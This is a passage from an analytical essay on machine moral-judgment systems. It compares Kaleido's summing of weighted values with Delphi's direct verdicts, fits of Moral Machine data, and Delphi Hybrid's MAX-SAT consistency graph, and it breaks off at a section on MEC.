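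Calibration supports this explanation. The team fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that computes a probability for each label from a weighted combination of its inputs. If its inputs are the three totals, it has about a dozen adjustable numbers, far too few to learn much about morality. It can learn, for example, that annotators of one dataset call an act neutral unless opposition exceeds support by a wide margin. Calibration added 14.8 points on Social Chemistry, closing half the gap to Delphi, but less than one point on the two-label datasets, which have no neutral label. Kaleido's scores evidently contained useful information that the raw sum converted into the wrong labels.

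Even with calibration, Kaleido trails Delphi by 8 to 15 points. On Social Bias Frames, part of the remaining gap may come from the considerations themselves. For the online posts in this dataset, the opposing considerations Kaleido listed most often were respect, equality, tolerance and the right to privacy, which seems sensible. The supporting ones it listed most often were freedom of speech, humor and honesty. Someone judging whether a racist joke is acceptable may well give no credit for the humor, but Kaleido's sum counts humor in the joke's favor.

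### Why Delphi's lead is weak evidence against decomposition

The two systems differ in supervision, size and computation as well as in method, so the table alone doesn't show that predicting a verdict directly works better than scoring considerations.

The largest difference between Delphi and Kaleido is probably supervision. Delphi was trained on 1.4 million human judgments from these same four datasets, and training on just 1,400 of them brought a smaller model within a few points of its full score. Before calibration, Kaleido had not been trained on any verdicts from these datasets. Sorensen and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

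Model size also matters, but probably less. Delphi is nearly four times as large as the Kaleido model in the table, but starting Delphi from T5-large, which is smaller than either, lowered its accuracy on two labels by only 2 points. Unless size matters much more for scoring considerations than for predicting verdicts, it explains little of a gap of 8 points or more.

Kaleido uses more computation than Delphi, at least if one counts steps. Delphi answers once, while Kaleido generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties, scores each for relevance, and then scores those it keeps for valence, which takes more than a hundred operations for one verdict. So extra steps at this stage don't make up for missing labels.

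Sorensen and colleagues don't include two controls that would make the test fairer. One is to ask Flan-T5 for the verdict directly, with no training on moral data, and compare its answer with the sum. The other is to train two copies of Flan-T5 on the Norm Bank, one to predict the verdict and one to fit weights for the considerations.

Their paper does contain a rougher version of the comparison. In a separate experiment on ETHICS, they skipped the list and gave Kaleido hand-written queries. For commonsense morality, they used one valence query per case, with no adding up. This scored 71.5% on the ordinary test and 64.7% on the Hard Test, while the full sum scored 77.9% on the ETHICS part of the Norm Bank. Both methods use the same model, so the 6-point difference between the ordinary test and the Norm Bank could come from consulting several considerations. But the Norm Bank uses only the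 short cases from ETHICS, while the original test also has long stories from Reddit. The result is encouraging for decomposition but not strong evidence, because the two sets of cases may not match.

The same experiment covered the other parts of ETHICS. For utilitarianism, the researchers asked Kaleido whether the value of pleasure supports or opposes statements such as "this situation is more pleasurable than that one", and added up the valence scores for four such statements about each pair of situations. Kaleido scored 76.5%, while ChatGPT scored 59.4% with examples in its prompt. ChatGPT did better on commonsense morality, at 80.3%, and the two were about equal on justice and deontology. Kaleido can evidently judge valence in tasks it wasn't trained on, but its 17.5% on justice is far below the 59.9% that ALBERT-xxlarge reached after training on the labels. None of these results tests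 adding up different considerations, because each case involves only one.

### How good are the scores?

If Kaleido's final verdict is poor, one can look for the part at fault. The evidence is weakest for its relevance scores. The researchers collected 18 human ratings for each of 700 considerations and compared Kaleido's relevance score with the share of people who called the consideration relevant. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the size of the model. At a correlation of 0.30, the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in human ratings. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, had the lowest correlation, and the researchers suspect its scores are overconfident.

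This is a hard test, though. All 700 considerations came from GPT-4's own lists, and two raters agreed 90% of the time on whether a consideration was relevant. With so little variation in the ratings, even a good score would be unlikely to correlate strongly with them. Kaleido might separate honesty from punctuality very well and still be poor at ranking honesty against trust.

But the sum depends on that ranking, because the filter has already removed the irrelevant candidates and the relevance scores only weigh the remaining ones against one another. An ablation could set every remaining candidate's relevance to 1 and check whether accuracy falls. Sorensen and colleagues report no such test for verdicts, so the weights may contribute very little.

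Kaleido's valence labels look better. Crowdworkers judged 92.0% of them correct, close to the 93.1% for GPT-4's. Only 72.3% of the labels from the smallest version, with 60 million parameters, were judged correct, so the task needs a reasonably large model. The 92.0% figure may slightly overstate the labels' accuracy. Kaleido's labels match GPT-4's in 80.8% of test cases, yet raters approved more than 90% of both, so they must sometimes have accepted either of two different labels. A reader may not mind whether autonomy "supports" an act or "could go either way", but the choice changes the total when the scores are added up.

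Small errors also accumulate across a list. If each valence had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, about half of all lists of eight considerations would contain at least one error. Many of these errors won't change the verdict, but some will when the totals are close.

The team tested the lists by showing crowdworkers one from Kaleido and one from GPT-4 and asking which was better. Kaleido won 55.5% of the time. They also trained a model of the same size on the same data to write the whole list in one pass, with no candidates to filter, and it won only 42.5% of the time. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because the base model and the training data are the same. It shows that generating many candidates and filtering them produces better lists but takes more computation.

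The win rates are harder to compare because people tend to prefer longer lists. Kaleido averaged 8.2 items, the one-pass model 6.8 and GPT-4 7.0. A version of Kaleido with looser settings averaged 11.1 items and won 58.0%, while one with stricter settings averaged 5.0 and won 39.0%. The effect of the relevance filter is clearer when the lists are of similar length. Without the filter, Kaleido averaged 11.2 items and won 51.9%, about 6 points less than the looser version. Each rate is based on about 400 judgments, so a difference of that size could partly be due to chance.

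These ratings measure the quality of the lists, not the verdicts, and a better list might not lead to a better verdict. People rated the looser version highest for coverage, but a longer list can also contain more repetitions, each of which adds to the total.

The team also checked for false balance, which means finding something to say for both sides when one has no case. They wrote ten plainly good acts, such as making a friend smile, and ten plainly bad ones, such as neglecting one's child. Kaleido listed no opposing considerations for the good acts and no supporting ones for the bad. This is reassuring, but the bad acts include "genocide" but not genocide that creates jobs, the version that misled Delphi. Kaleido might well list employment in support of that version. Employment's total should then be small compared with the considerations against, but the published tests don't settle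 the question.

### Other ways to combine the same scores

Perhaps Kaleido's scores are fine and the mistake is adding them. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested part of this idea by feeding Kaleido's relevance and valence scores into a different rule, the Nash product, which economists use to model bargaining. For each option, the rule raises every party's benefit to the power of that party's weight and multiplies the results. It penalizes an option that does very badly by one party more than a sum would, because in a sum a large gain elsewhere can make up for the loss. Here, the considerations are the parties, relevance is their weight and valence is the benefit.

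The rule requires benefits of at least 1, so for the white lie one could add 1 to each valence. With the three original considerations, the product is about 1.76 for support and 2.57 for opposition. With kindness included, it is 2.71 for support and 2.66 for opposition. Adding kindness therefore changes the verdict from opposition to support, as it does with the sum.

Moore and colleagues found that the two rules disagreed in only 1,521 of 98,694 cases, about 1.5%. In one of these, Owen sends flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name, hoping the couple will reconcile. The considerations include protecting Jake's emotional well-being and the girlfriend's right not to be deceived. The verdict is to oppose the act under the sum rule and to support it under the product rule.

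Moore and colleagues asked people to choose the best compromise between three groups affected by a health policy, in cases where the sum and the product give different answers. Without a chart to help them, people chose the product's option in 116 of 216 responses and the sum's in 37. That is a clear preference for the product, but it concerns sharing benefits between groups, and people may weigh honesty against kindness differently. Moore and colleagues didn't check which rule matches human moral labels more often.

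The 1.5% is more useful for explaining Kaleido's accuracy. Moore and colleagues describe it as a ballpark figure that depends on how one scales the inputs. If replacing the sum with the product also changes 1.5% of verdicts in the Norm Bank, it could raise accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Delphi's lead is many times larger, so most of the gap would have to come from the list, the scores, the mapping to labels, or something that neither a sum nor a product captures.

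Another option is to keep the sum and learn its weights. Kaleido's relevance scores come from imitating GPT-4's lists and are not corrected using verdicts. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), a system that judges whether a request to an AI model is harmful, scores harms and benefits and combines them with 28 adjustable parameters. Its developers fitted these to 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. After fitting, effects with a low likelihood had almost no weight. Learned weights can correct a sum that gives too much weight to some type of consideration, whereas label calibration adjusts only the step from totals to labels. Learning the weights requires labelled verdicts, which makes the method less different from direct prediction.

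### Inspecting and removing values

Another reason to use a sum, besides accuracy, is that people can inspect the list for errors. In the driving example, they can see at once that the duty to follow traffic laws wrongly counts against a legal act.

A user can also remove a value by setting its weight to zero. In the invented example with three considerations, removing honesty leaves 0.710 for support and 0.520 for opposition, which changes the verdict on the lie to acceptable. But trust still counts against the lie, for reasons close to honesty. To get a verdict that ignores honesty altogether, a user would also have to find and remove its near-synonyms, which may take some care because Kaleido's lists are so repetitive.

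In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how well Kaleido's scores work for a related kind of steering. They gave several systems a target profile, such as high care and low authority, and asked them to pick the response that fitted it best. One dataset contained chatbot answers to moral questions, labelled for six values, and another contained answers labelled for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. For Kaleido, they turned valence into a single score, with 1 for support, 0.5 for either and 0 for opposition, and left relevance out. They then chose the response whose scores were closest to the target.

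Kaleido did only marginally better than picking at random. A general language model did best when it scored all the responses together and had a few scored examples in its prompt. With a model about Kaleido's size, even this method was right only 55% to 59% of the time, so the task is hard for more than just Kaleido. The task is also quite different from what Kaleido learned to do, particularly when the attribute is verbosity. Both systems that scored attributes and then applied a fixed rule were less biased towards responses with high scores on every value than a model that read the profile and chose directly. This is an advantage of separating the scores from the choice. However, Adams and colleagues measured fit to a profile, not agreement with human verdicts.

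### Entropy as a sign of disagreement

The totals also show how close the decision was. Dividing each total by the sum of all three turns them into shares. *Entropy* measures how evenly these shares are spread. It is zero if one outcome has the entire share and about 1.58 bits if all three are equal. In the invented example, the lie has an entropy of 1.35 bits with three considerations and 1.39 with kindness included. An act with shares of 3% support, 92% opposition and 5% either would have an entropy of only 0.48.

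Sorensen and colleagues suspected that people would disagree more about acts with high entropy, since the answer then depends on which value a person puts first. They tested this on MoralChoice, which has 687 clear and 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, and on Social Chemistry, where they compared rules that annotators expected at least 99% of people to accept with rules that annotators expected fewer than half to accept. In both datasets, cases with higher entropy were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial, although Kaleido was not trained to predict this. The Social Chemistry test is indirect, because its labels are annotators' guesses about how many people would agree rather than counts of people who did.

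Direct predictors can also express uncertainty, but the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested were only slightly less certain about contested cases than about clear ones. The two experiments used different cases and measures, so they don't establish that Kaleido is better at expressing uncertainty. Kaleido does, however, provide a way to find out where the uncertainty comes from. Entropy can be high because honesty firmly opposes an act and kindness firmly supports it, or because Kaleido's scores don't clearly show whether any of the considerations supports or opposes the act. People might well disagree in the first situation, while in the second the description may just be too short. A single probability from a direct predictor doesn't distinguish between the two.

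Entropy can't predict who will disagree because it depends only on the description of the act, not on the people judging it. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people on how harmful 150 prompts to an AI system were. The raters' traits, such as their education and experience of toxic content, helped explain the disagreement, as did interactions between these traits and the content of the prompts. To capture this, a system like Kaleido would need different weights for different people, but its relevance score is the same for everyone.

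## What adding up costs when the training data are the same: Moral Machine choices

Delphi learned from human verdicts and Kaleido from lists that GPT-4 wrote, so we can't tell from the gap between them how much accuracy is lost by adding up considerations. A cleaner comparison is to fit an additive rule and a more flexible one to the same human decisions. The Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, collected about 40 million decisions that can be used for this. The car can stay in its lane or swerve, and either choice kills somebody. The potential victims include a girl, a homeless person, a female doctor, a criminal and a cat. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal.

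The models fitted to these choices take coded features as input, not text. Numbers represent the details of each dilemma, such as two old men on the left, one dog on the right, and the car heading left. The researchers have already listed the considerations, so a model can't omit one or misinterpret a story. The data are therefore a good test of the aggregation rule, but they don't test whether a model can generate the considerations itself.

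### One set of weights per person

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes each outcome with 18 abstract features, such as young, female, doctor and crossing on red. Every respondent has a weight for each feature, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. A female doctor therefore adds to the totals for "female", "doctor" and "human". If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying, the probability of swerving is 1/(1 + e^−U). This gives 50% when the two values are equal and 88% when the value of swerving is higher by 2. The model is hierarchical, meaning it treats each person's weights as variations on a group average, which allows reasonable estimates for a person from only a few of their choices.

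The data were 130,000 decisions, the first 13 from each of 10,000 respondents. Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 people, trained on eight decisions from each and predicted the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones. The first has one weight per character and the second has one weight per abstract feature, with the weights shared by everyone in both. The third fits each person's weights from that person's decisions alone. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves without giving numbers, and report gains from the abstract features, the individual weights and the group average.

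All four models are additive, so these gains don't show whether adding up is a mistake. A model with a separate weight for each character can produce any verdict that the 18 feature weights can, so the abstract features must help by leaving fewer weights to learn. A good list of considerations can therefore reduce the number of labels a model needs, even if it doesn't expand the range of verdicts the model can produce.

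Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, refitted the hierarchical model to a German experiment in which 201 people driving in virtual reality repeatedly chose which of two lanes to hit. The model predicted 82% of decisions. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when the weights also depended on each driver's answers to general questions, such as whether protecting oneself comes before protecting others, though this result varied a lot depending on how the data were split. Sivill criticizes the weighted sum as an oversimplification of moral thought, but every version of the model in the paper uses one.

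### A neural network on the same decisions

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) directly tests the effect of adding up considerations, using 15.2 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save. Its additive model, "Hybrid", scores each group by multiplying the number of each type of character by that type's weight and adding the results. It then applies a penalty if saving the group requires a swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally. Counting the two penalties, the model has 22 weights, which are the same for everyone.

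The neural network receives the same information, encoded as 42 numbers. It has over 3,000 parameters and can combine its inputs freely. Both models were trained from scratch on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested on the rest.

The table also gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random case where people saved the left side above a random case where they didn't.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
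|---|---|---|
| Swerving and crossing signal only | 63.0 | 0.631 |
| Characters only | 71.9 | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 75.6 | 0.814 |
| Hybrid plus six contrasts between groups | 76.0 | 0.823 |
| Plus further contrasts | 76.4 | 0.825 |
| Plus two-way combinations | 76.4 | 0.829 |
| Plus three-way combinations | 76.8 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8 | 0.833 |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4 | 0.890 |

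Adding up lowered the score by 1.2 points. The last row is a ceiling, much like the oracle's score on Scruples. It shows the result of predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma, where the majority is calculated from the same decisions being predicted. Even these predictions are wrong for 19.6% of decisions, so most of Hybrid's errors reflect disagreement between people.

The 1.2-point loss from adding up is small next to Delphi's lead over Kaleido, which was at least 8 points even after calibration. But I would not assume the same loss for everyday acts described in text. The Moral Machine mostly varies one factor at a time, such as age or gender, which leaves few opportunities for factors to combine. Whether it is rude to ignore a phone call may depend much more on how factors combine.

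The additive rule does better when there is little training data. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier paper on 12.5 million decisions, found that the network overtook the additive models only above about 100,000 decisions, whereas Kim and colleagues trained on at most 1,024.

A network can also predict choices better than the hierarchical model when there are no *interactions*, meaning that no feature's effect depends on another feature. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared the two on simulated respondents who all chose by weighted sums. The network did better when the respondents' weights had a skewed distribution, because the hierarchical model assumes a normal, bell-shaped one. Showing that interactions matter therefore requires naming them and checking that adding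 them closes the gap.

### The combinations that closed the gap

Agrawal and colleagues did this by looking for dilemmas where Hybrid disagreed with the network, rather than with people, because Hybrid's largest disagreements with people were often due to noise in the data. In the dilemma with the largest such error, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the humans. The network predicted 16.8% for the first dilemma, which is far more believable than the recorded 99.4%.

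The disagreements with the network made more sense. In an example from the earlier paper, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and swerving would kill a cat that is crossing legally. People spared the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7% and the additive model 41.1%. The additive model has one penalty for crossing illegally and one for swerving, and together they outweigh the difference in value between the woman and the cat. Those penalties are about right when both groups are human, but people evidently care much less about illegal crossing when the alternative is killing a cat.

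Some large errors don't affect accuracy. When the car was heading for a man, and a boy was in the other lane, people spared the man 11.3% of the time, while the additive model predicted 41.7%. In both cases the boy is spared more often, so the prediction counts as correct. The AUC is worth reading alongside the accuracy because it reflects some errors in the strength of a preference.

The researchers then added six contrasts: humans against animals, old against young, more against fewer, fat against fit, male against female, and high against low status. Each is a term that applies only when the two groups differ in that way. In the earlier paper, the contrasts closed 0.8 of the 1.1 points between the additive model and the network. In the later one, they closed 0.4 of the 1.2 points. The difference may partly reflect coding, since the earlier additive model recorded only whether a character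 was present, so the "more against fewer" term had more information to add.

In later rounds, the researchers split the contrasts more finely, such as by separating criminals from other humans, and combined them with the crossing signal and the car's direction. The final model is still a weighted sum, now with about 210 weights, and it matches the network's accuracy. This match is partly by design, because the researchers stopped when the two were as close as they could get them.

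Finding the right terms took human judgment. An automatic search that started from 1,562 features, including products of two or three inputs, never got above 75.9%. The term "humans against animals" depends on which of the twenty characters are on each side, so no product of three inputs can express it. Moral vocabulary may be useful to a pipeline because a single familiar phrase can stand for a complicated function of the raw facts.

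Hybrid uses the same weights for everyone, so an apparent interaction could also come from averaging over people who each simply add but have different weights. One finding avoids this problem. Suppose the choice is between a girl and an old woman, and the experimenter adds an adult woman to both sides. The two additions cancel in any sum of character values, whatever weights a person has, so the choice should not change. But when the girl was crossing illegally and the car was heading for her, Moral Machine users saved her 66% of the time when she was alone and 53% when the adult was with her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for breaking the law but not an adult.

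Kim's model counts illegal crossings per person, so it could explain that fall as the adult adding a second offence. But by the same reasoning, adding the adult should raise the rate when the girl's side is crossing legally and the other side illegally. The rate in that case was 89% without the adult and 87% with her.

The team tested this effect and two others in experiments with preregistered predictions and about 2,000 online participants. Three of the four changes they predicted in the child dilemmas were statistically significant, as was one of the eight comparisons where they expected no change. But their results table shows the illegally crossing child doing better with an adult than alone (for example, 70% against 65%), which is the reverse of both the Moral Machine pattern and the paper's own description. The column labels may be swapped, but until that is clear, the replication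 is weaker than it sounds.

In another experiment, participants treated a missing crossing signal differently depending on who was in the road. With no signal, they saved an athletic man in the car's path 44% of the time, close to the midpoint between the rates for legal and illegal crossing (46%). They saved a large man in the same situation 15% of the time, compared with a midpoint of 27%. In the remaining experiment, participants saved criminals over dogs less often than they saved other humans over dogs, which a lower weight for criminals would also predict.

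A newer and larger network gave similar results. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on coded Moral Machine scenarios. It correctly predicted 77.1% of decisions on 1.7 million scenarios it had not seen. They extracted a weight for each character from the network and added up the weights on each side. The sum picked the same side as the network 92.1% of the time, while always choosing the more common side would have matched it 77.7% of the time. The remaining 7.9% reflects both true interactions and errors in the extracted weights. The paper doesn't compare how accurately the sum and the network predict human choices.

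### Four cases that no fixed sum gets right

Interactions in the Moral Machine mostly change how much a feature matters. If an interaction instead turns a reason for an act into a reason against it, a sum of fixed scores can be guaranteed to fail.

Suppose a patient has a serious diagnosis, and the two features are whether the patient wants to know it and whether the doctor tells them. Telling a patient who wants to know is acceptable, and so is staying silent with one who doesn't. The verdict is "acceptable" when both features or neither are present, and "wrong" when exactly one is.

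Let the wish to know contribute *a* when present and *a′* when absent, and telling contribute *b* when present and *b′* when absent. An act is acceptable if its total is at least a threshold *t*.

- Both features: a + b ≥ t
- Neither feature: a′ + b′ ≥ t
- Only the wish to know: a + b′ < t
- Only the telling: a′ + b < t

Adding the first two lines gives a + a′ + b + b′ ≥ 2t, and adding the last two gives a + a′ + b + b′ < 2t. These contradict each other, so the four conditions can't all hold. No choice of weights or threshold gets more than three of the four cases right, however much training data there is.

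Average effects also miss this kind of pattern. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with people on 10,000 generated dilemmas, using nine averages such as how much being young rather than elderly changes the chance of being spared. In the doctor example, telling makes the act acceptable for one patient and wrong for the other, so telling has an average effect of zero, and so does the patient's wish. A model could match people on all nine averages and still combine the factors differently.

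A sum can, however, represent strict priority between considerations, as a non-moral experiment illustrates. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the method of Agrawal and colleagues, using one language model to predict people's choices and another to rewrite the simpler model. Participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each approved or rejected. Several of the best rewritten models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert. This moves them towards take-the-best, a rule under which the most reliable expert who prefers one product decides alone. The researchers write that rule as a sum with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so lower-ranked experts can never outvote a higher-ranked one. A sum can give a duty strict priority over other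 considerations in the same way.

### Adding up scores that change with the case

The proof assumes that telling contributes the same amount whether or not the patient wants to know. A pipeline that rescores each consideration after reading the whole case doesn't have this limit. Here are invented scores for two considerations, openness and respect for the patient's wishes, with a threshold of zero:

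| Case | Openness | Respect for wishes | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to know, doctor tells | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.5 | acceptable |
| Doesn't want to know, doctor is silent | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.7 | acceptable |
| Wants to know, doctor is silent | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 | wrong |
| Doesn't want to know, doctor tells | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | wrong |

All four verdicts are now right, and the aggregation rule is still a plain sum. The score for respect depends on whether the doctor's behavior matches the patient's wish, so it already includes the interaction. Kaleido can in principle produce such scores because it scores relevance and valence separately for each act, as with consent to a kiss. COMETH, a system that extracts features of a situation and learns their weights, is closer in design to the Moral Machine models.

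Adding up scores therefore restricts which verdicts an "additive" system can reach if the scores are fixed, but restricts almost nothing if they depend on the whole case. In the extreme, a pipeline could list a single consideration called "being the right thing to do" and score it in context, which would amount to predicting the verdict directly.

Rescoring hides some of the reasoning. In the final model of Agrawal and colleagues, a reader can look up how much "humans against animals" counts and when it applies. In a pipeline with contextual scores, a reader can see that respect for wishes got −0.9, but not which facts produced that score or what it would be if one of them changed.

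An ablation could test how much a particular pipeline relies on this freedom. It would replace each consideration's valence with its average over all cases and measure how far accuracy falls.

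## Adding ethical principles and theories to trained judges: Delphi Hybrid and MEC

The Moral Machine models start from considerations that researchers have already coded as numbers. Researchers can also build an explicit structure around a trained judge that reads ordinary text, such as Delphi. Delphi Hybrid runs Delphi on several forms of an act, adds verdicts from written moral rules, and looks for judgments that are consistent with each other. MEC (maximizing expected choiceworthiness) trains a separate judge for each of three ethical theories and adds up their scores.

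Delphi Hybrid allows a fairer comparison than Kaleido did, because Delphi is both the baseline and a component of the hybrid. Both rely on the same training judgments from the Norm Bank. But the hybrid also calls Delphi more times, uses other models, and has weights that the team tuned.

### How Delphi Hybrid turns one act into many judgments

Jiang and colleagues built the hybrid to handle queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which Delphi on its own approves of. They again took the idea from Rawls, who in 1971 amended his earlier procedure and argued that principles of justice and patterns in people's judgments should correct each other, a method philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. In the hybrid, Delphi supplies the patterns, and the principles come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to write down the moral system that most thoughtful people use without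 stating it. His ten rules cover killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving, among other things. Jiang and colleagues don't endorse Gert's theory and note that other rules would work in the same framework.

The system first uses grammatical rules to split the description at conjunctions such as "because", adverbs such as "when" and prepositions such as "by". "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes the main event "shooting a bear" and the secondary event "save your child". GPT-3 then paraphrases the whole event. The system keeps a paraphrase only if it is similar in length to the original, the same participants play the same roles, and the two imply each other. Delphi labels the original, the paraphrases and the parts as positive, neutral or negative.

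To apply a rule like "do not kill" to free text, the team used COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million items of commonsense knowledge, which infers probable unstated details of an event. In the bear example, it infers that the person wanted "to protect yourself", needed "to have a gun" and would seem "brave". COMET produces five inferences for each of eleven types of relation, or up to 55 per event. The system counts the morally loaded words in them, and hand-written conditions convert the counts into verdicts. Under one condition, an event is probably neutral if it suggests protecting consciousness more strongly than it suggests killing, since the aim of saving lives may justify a killing.

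These counts are a crude substitute for a principle. Stating a pleasant purpose for an act, which seems to lead to Delphi's error about genocide, could also lead COMET to generate protective words. The act would then be excused under the condition about saving lives, for much the same reason that Delphi excused it.

### Choosing which judgments to keep

Every judgment becomes a node in a *moral constraint graph*. An edge joins two nodes whose labels violate a logical relation between them, marking a conflict to resolve. One such relation is that nodes expressing the same moral concept should have the same label. The others are entailment, where one judgment implies another, and contradiction.

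The system resolves the conflicts by solving a *maximum satisfiability* problem, or MAX-SAT. In an ordinary satisfiability problem, a program looks for a way to make a whole set of logical conditions true at once. MAX-SAT is for sets where this may be impossible, and the program satisfies as many conditions as it can, counting some more heavily than others. In Delphi Hybrid, it maximizes

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

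Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgment *i* and 0 if not, and wᵢ is that judgment's weight. Each edge has a variable xᵢⱼ, which can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two judgments the edge joins. The total is the weight of all kept judgments plus one point for each resolved conflict. Delphi's verdicts on the original event and its paraphrases have weight 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the rules have weight 1. The team tuned these weights on development data. A majority vote among the remaining judgments gives the final verdict.

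The formula encourages consistency but doesn't guarantee it. Dropping a judgment lowers the score by that judgment's weight and raises it by one point for each conflict the judgment has with those still in the set. Dropping a verdict of weight 3 therefore raises the score only if the verdict has at least four such conflicts. "Do not kill" is one node among the others and can be outweighed, so a developer who wanted an absolute ban on approving genocide would have to add it as a condition that the solver may never break.

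### Mass genocide for the greater good

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the system with the query "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi on its own labels neutral. The graph has eleven nodes, and the weights below follow their formula.

| Judgment | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi on the original query | neutral | 3 |
| Delphi on "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" | negative | 3 |
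| Delphi on "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" | negative | 3 |
| Delphi on "mass genocide" | negative | 1 |
| Delphi on "achieve a greater good" | positive | 1 |
| "Do not kill" (two nodes) | negative | 1 each |
| Moral impartiality (two nodes) | negative | 1 each |
| Moral valency, the balance of good and bad terms (two nodes) | negative | 1 each |

Suppose the solver treats any two nodes with different labels as conflicting. There are then 19 conflicts: nine between the neutral node and the negative ones, nine between the positive node and the negative ones, and one between the neutral and the positive. Keeping all eleven judgments scores 17, the sum of the weights. Dropping only "achieve a greater good" lowers the weight to 16 but resolves ten conflicts, for a total of 26. Dropping Delphi's neutral verdict as well leaves a weight of 13 and resolves all 19 conflicts, for a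 total of 32. No other choice scores higher. The nine remaining nodes are all negative, so the verdict is negative, as in the published example.

With fewer edges in the graph, the solver could keep the mistaken neutral verdict. If that verdict conflicted only with the two paraphrases, dropping it would lose 3 points and gain 2, so the solver would keep it. Nine of the eleven nodes were negative from the start, so the vote would still go against genocide, and a simple majority vote gives the right answer here without any solver.

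Each of the three principles appears twice because the team implemented it in more than one way, such as for the whole event and for part of it. The number of votes a principle gets therefore depends on engineering choices. Kaleido's lists have a similar repetition problem, but the hybrid's developers can see and control the duplication.

### Do the principles help, or the extra questions?

For the main test, Jiang and colleagues collected morally charged queries from Delphi's public website on topics that Delphi finds difficult. Five annotators judged each query, and the majority judgment became its label. The team merged the positive and neutral labels, leaving two labels for scoring. Delphi Hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on these adversarial queries and 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank.

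The genocide graph suggests that the paraphrases, rather than Gert's rules, could explain the improvement. Delphi condemned the act in both paraphrases, so a majority vote over its answers to all three wordings would have corrected the error without any principles. The rules alone would also have corrected it, by six votes to Delphi's one.

The rules matter more in the bear example, which the team uses to show how the system works. Delphi gives one negative and one neutral answer for the event and a paraphrase of it. It also labels "shooting a bear" negative and "save your child" positive, so its four answers are tied two to two when positive is merged with neutral. Four of the five rule nodes are neutral and one is negative. Adding them produces a clear majority for neutral, the system's final verdict.

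Rules can settle a verdict that polling would leave undecided, but two illustrations can't show whether they usually do. The reported comparison is between Delphi and the complete hybrid, so it can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the paraphrases, the parts or the solver. An ablation could do so by running the same queries through versions with only the paraphrases, only the rules, or a plain vote in place of MAX-SAT. If the version with only paraphrases gained about 3.7 points, the principles would have contributed little beyond an explanation.

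When the team tuned the weights, Delphi's verdict on the whole event or a paraphrase counted three times as much as a rule. This weakly suggests that a single rule was a less reliable guide than a single answer from Delphi, though a group of rules can still outweigh that answer.

The choice of queries also favours the hybrid. If Delphi got a query wrong because of its wording, it has a good chance of getting a paraphrase right. A test set that concentrates on topics where Delphi does badly will contain more of these errors than ordinary data. On the Norm Bank, Delphi is usually right, so there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Even if the rules contributed nothing, one would therefore expect polling Delphi on paraphrases to produce a gain on difficult queries and a loss on ordinary ones.

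The hybrid also had help from the development data, which Jiang and colleagues used to choose the weights and to identify the morally loaded words that COMET's inferences might contain. It therefore benefited from some human effort that Delphi did not have, although the amount was tiny compared with the effort behind the Norm Bank.

### A gain on some queries and a loss on others

Jiang and colleagues call the loss on the Norm Bank minimal and the gain on adversarial queries relatively sizeable. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the share of queries that are adversarial. If that share is *q*, the average change is 3.7*q* − 2.0(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 35%. Few systems that answer everyday questions would receive that many adversarial queries.

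*An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' notes to their code release, describes the symbolic part as optional. A developer could, for example, run it only on queries that mention killing or another grave harm. Another component would then have to recognize those queries, and its mistakes would add to the system's.

The graph is meant to improve accuracy, but it also helps people diagnose and correct errors. When Delphi rates mass genocide for a greater good as neutral, a reader can't find out why. The graph shows that Delphi rates genocide alone negatively and a greater good positively, so the reader can guess that the second rating softened the first. The developer can then correct a rule or change its weight. Delphi+, the version trained on extra labels, doesn't let readers inspect its errors this way.

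The graph shows which judgments agree, but each of Delphi's nodes is still an unexplained prediction. For example, the graph doesn't explain why Delphi rates "in the name of the greater good" as negative and "for greater good" as neutral. Finding out would still require looking inside Delphi's neural network.

### MEC: a sum over ethical theories

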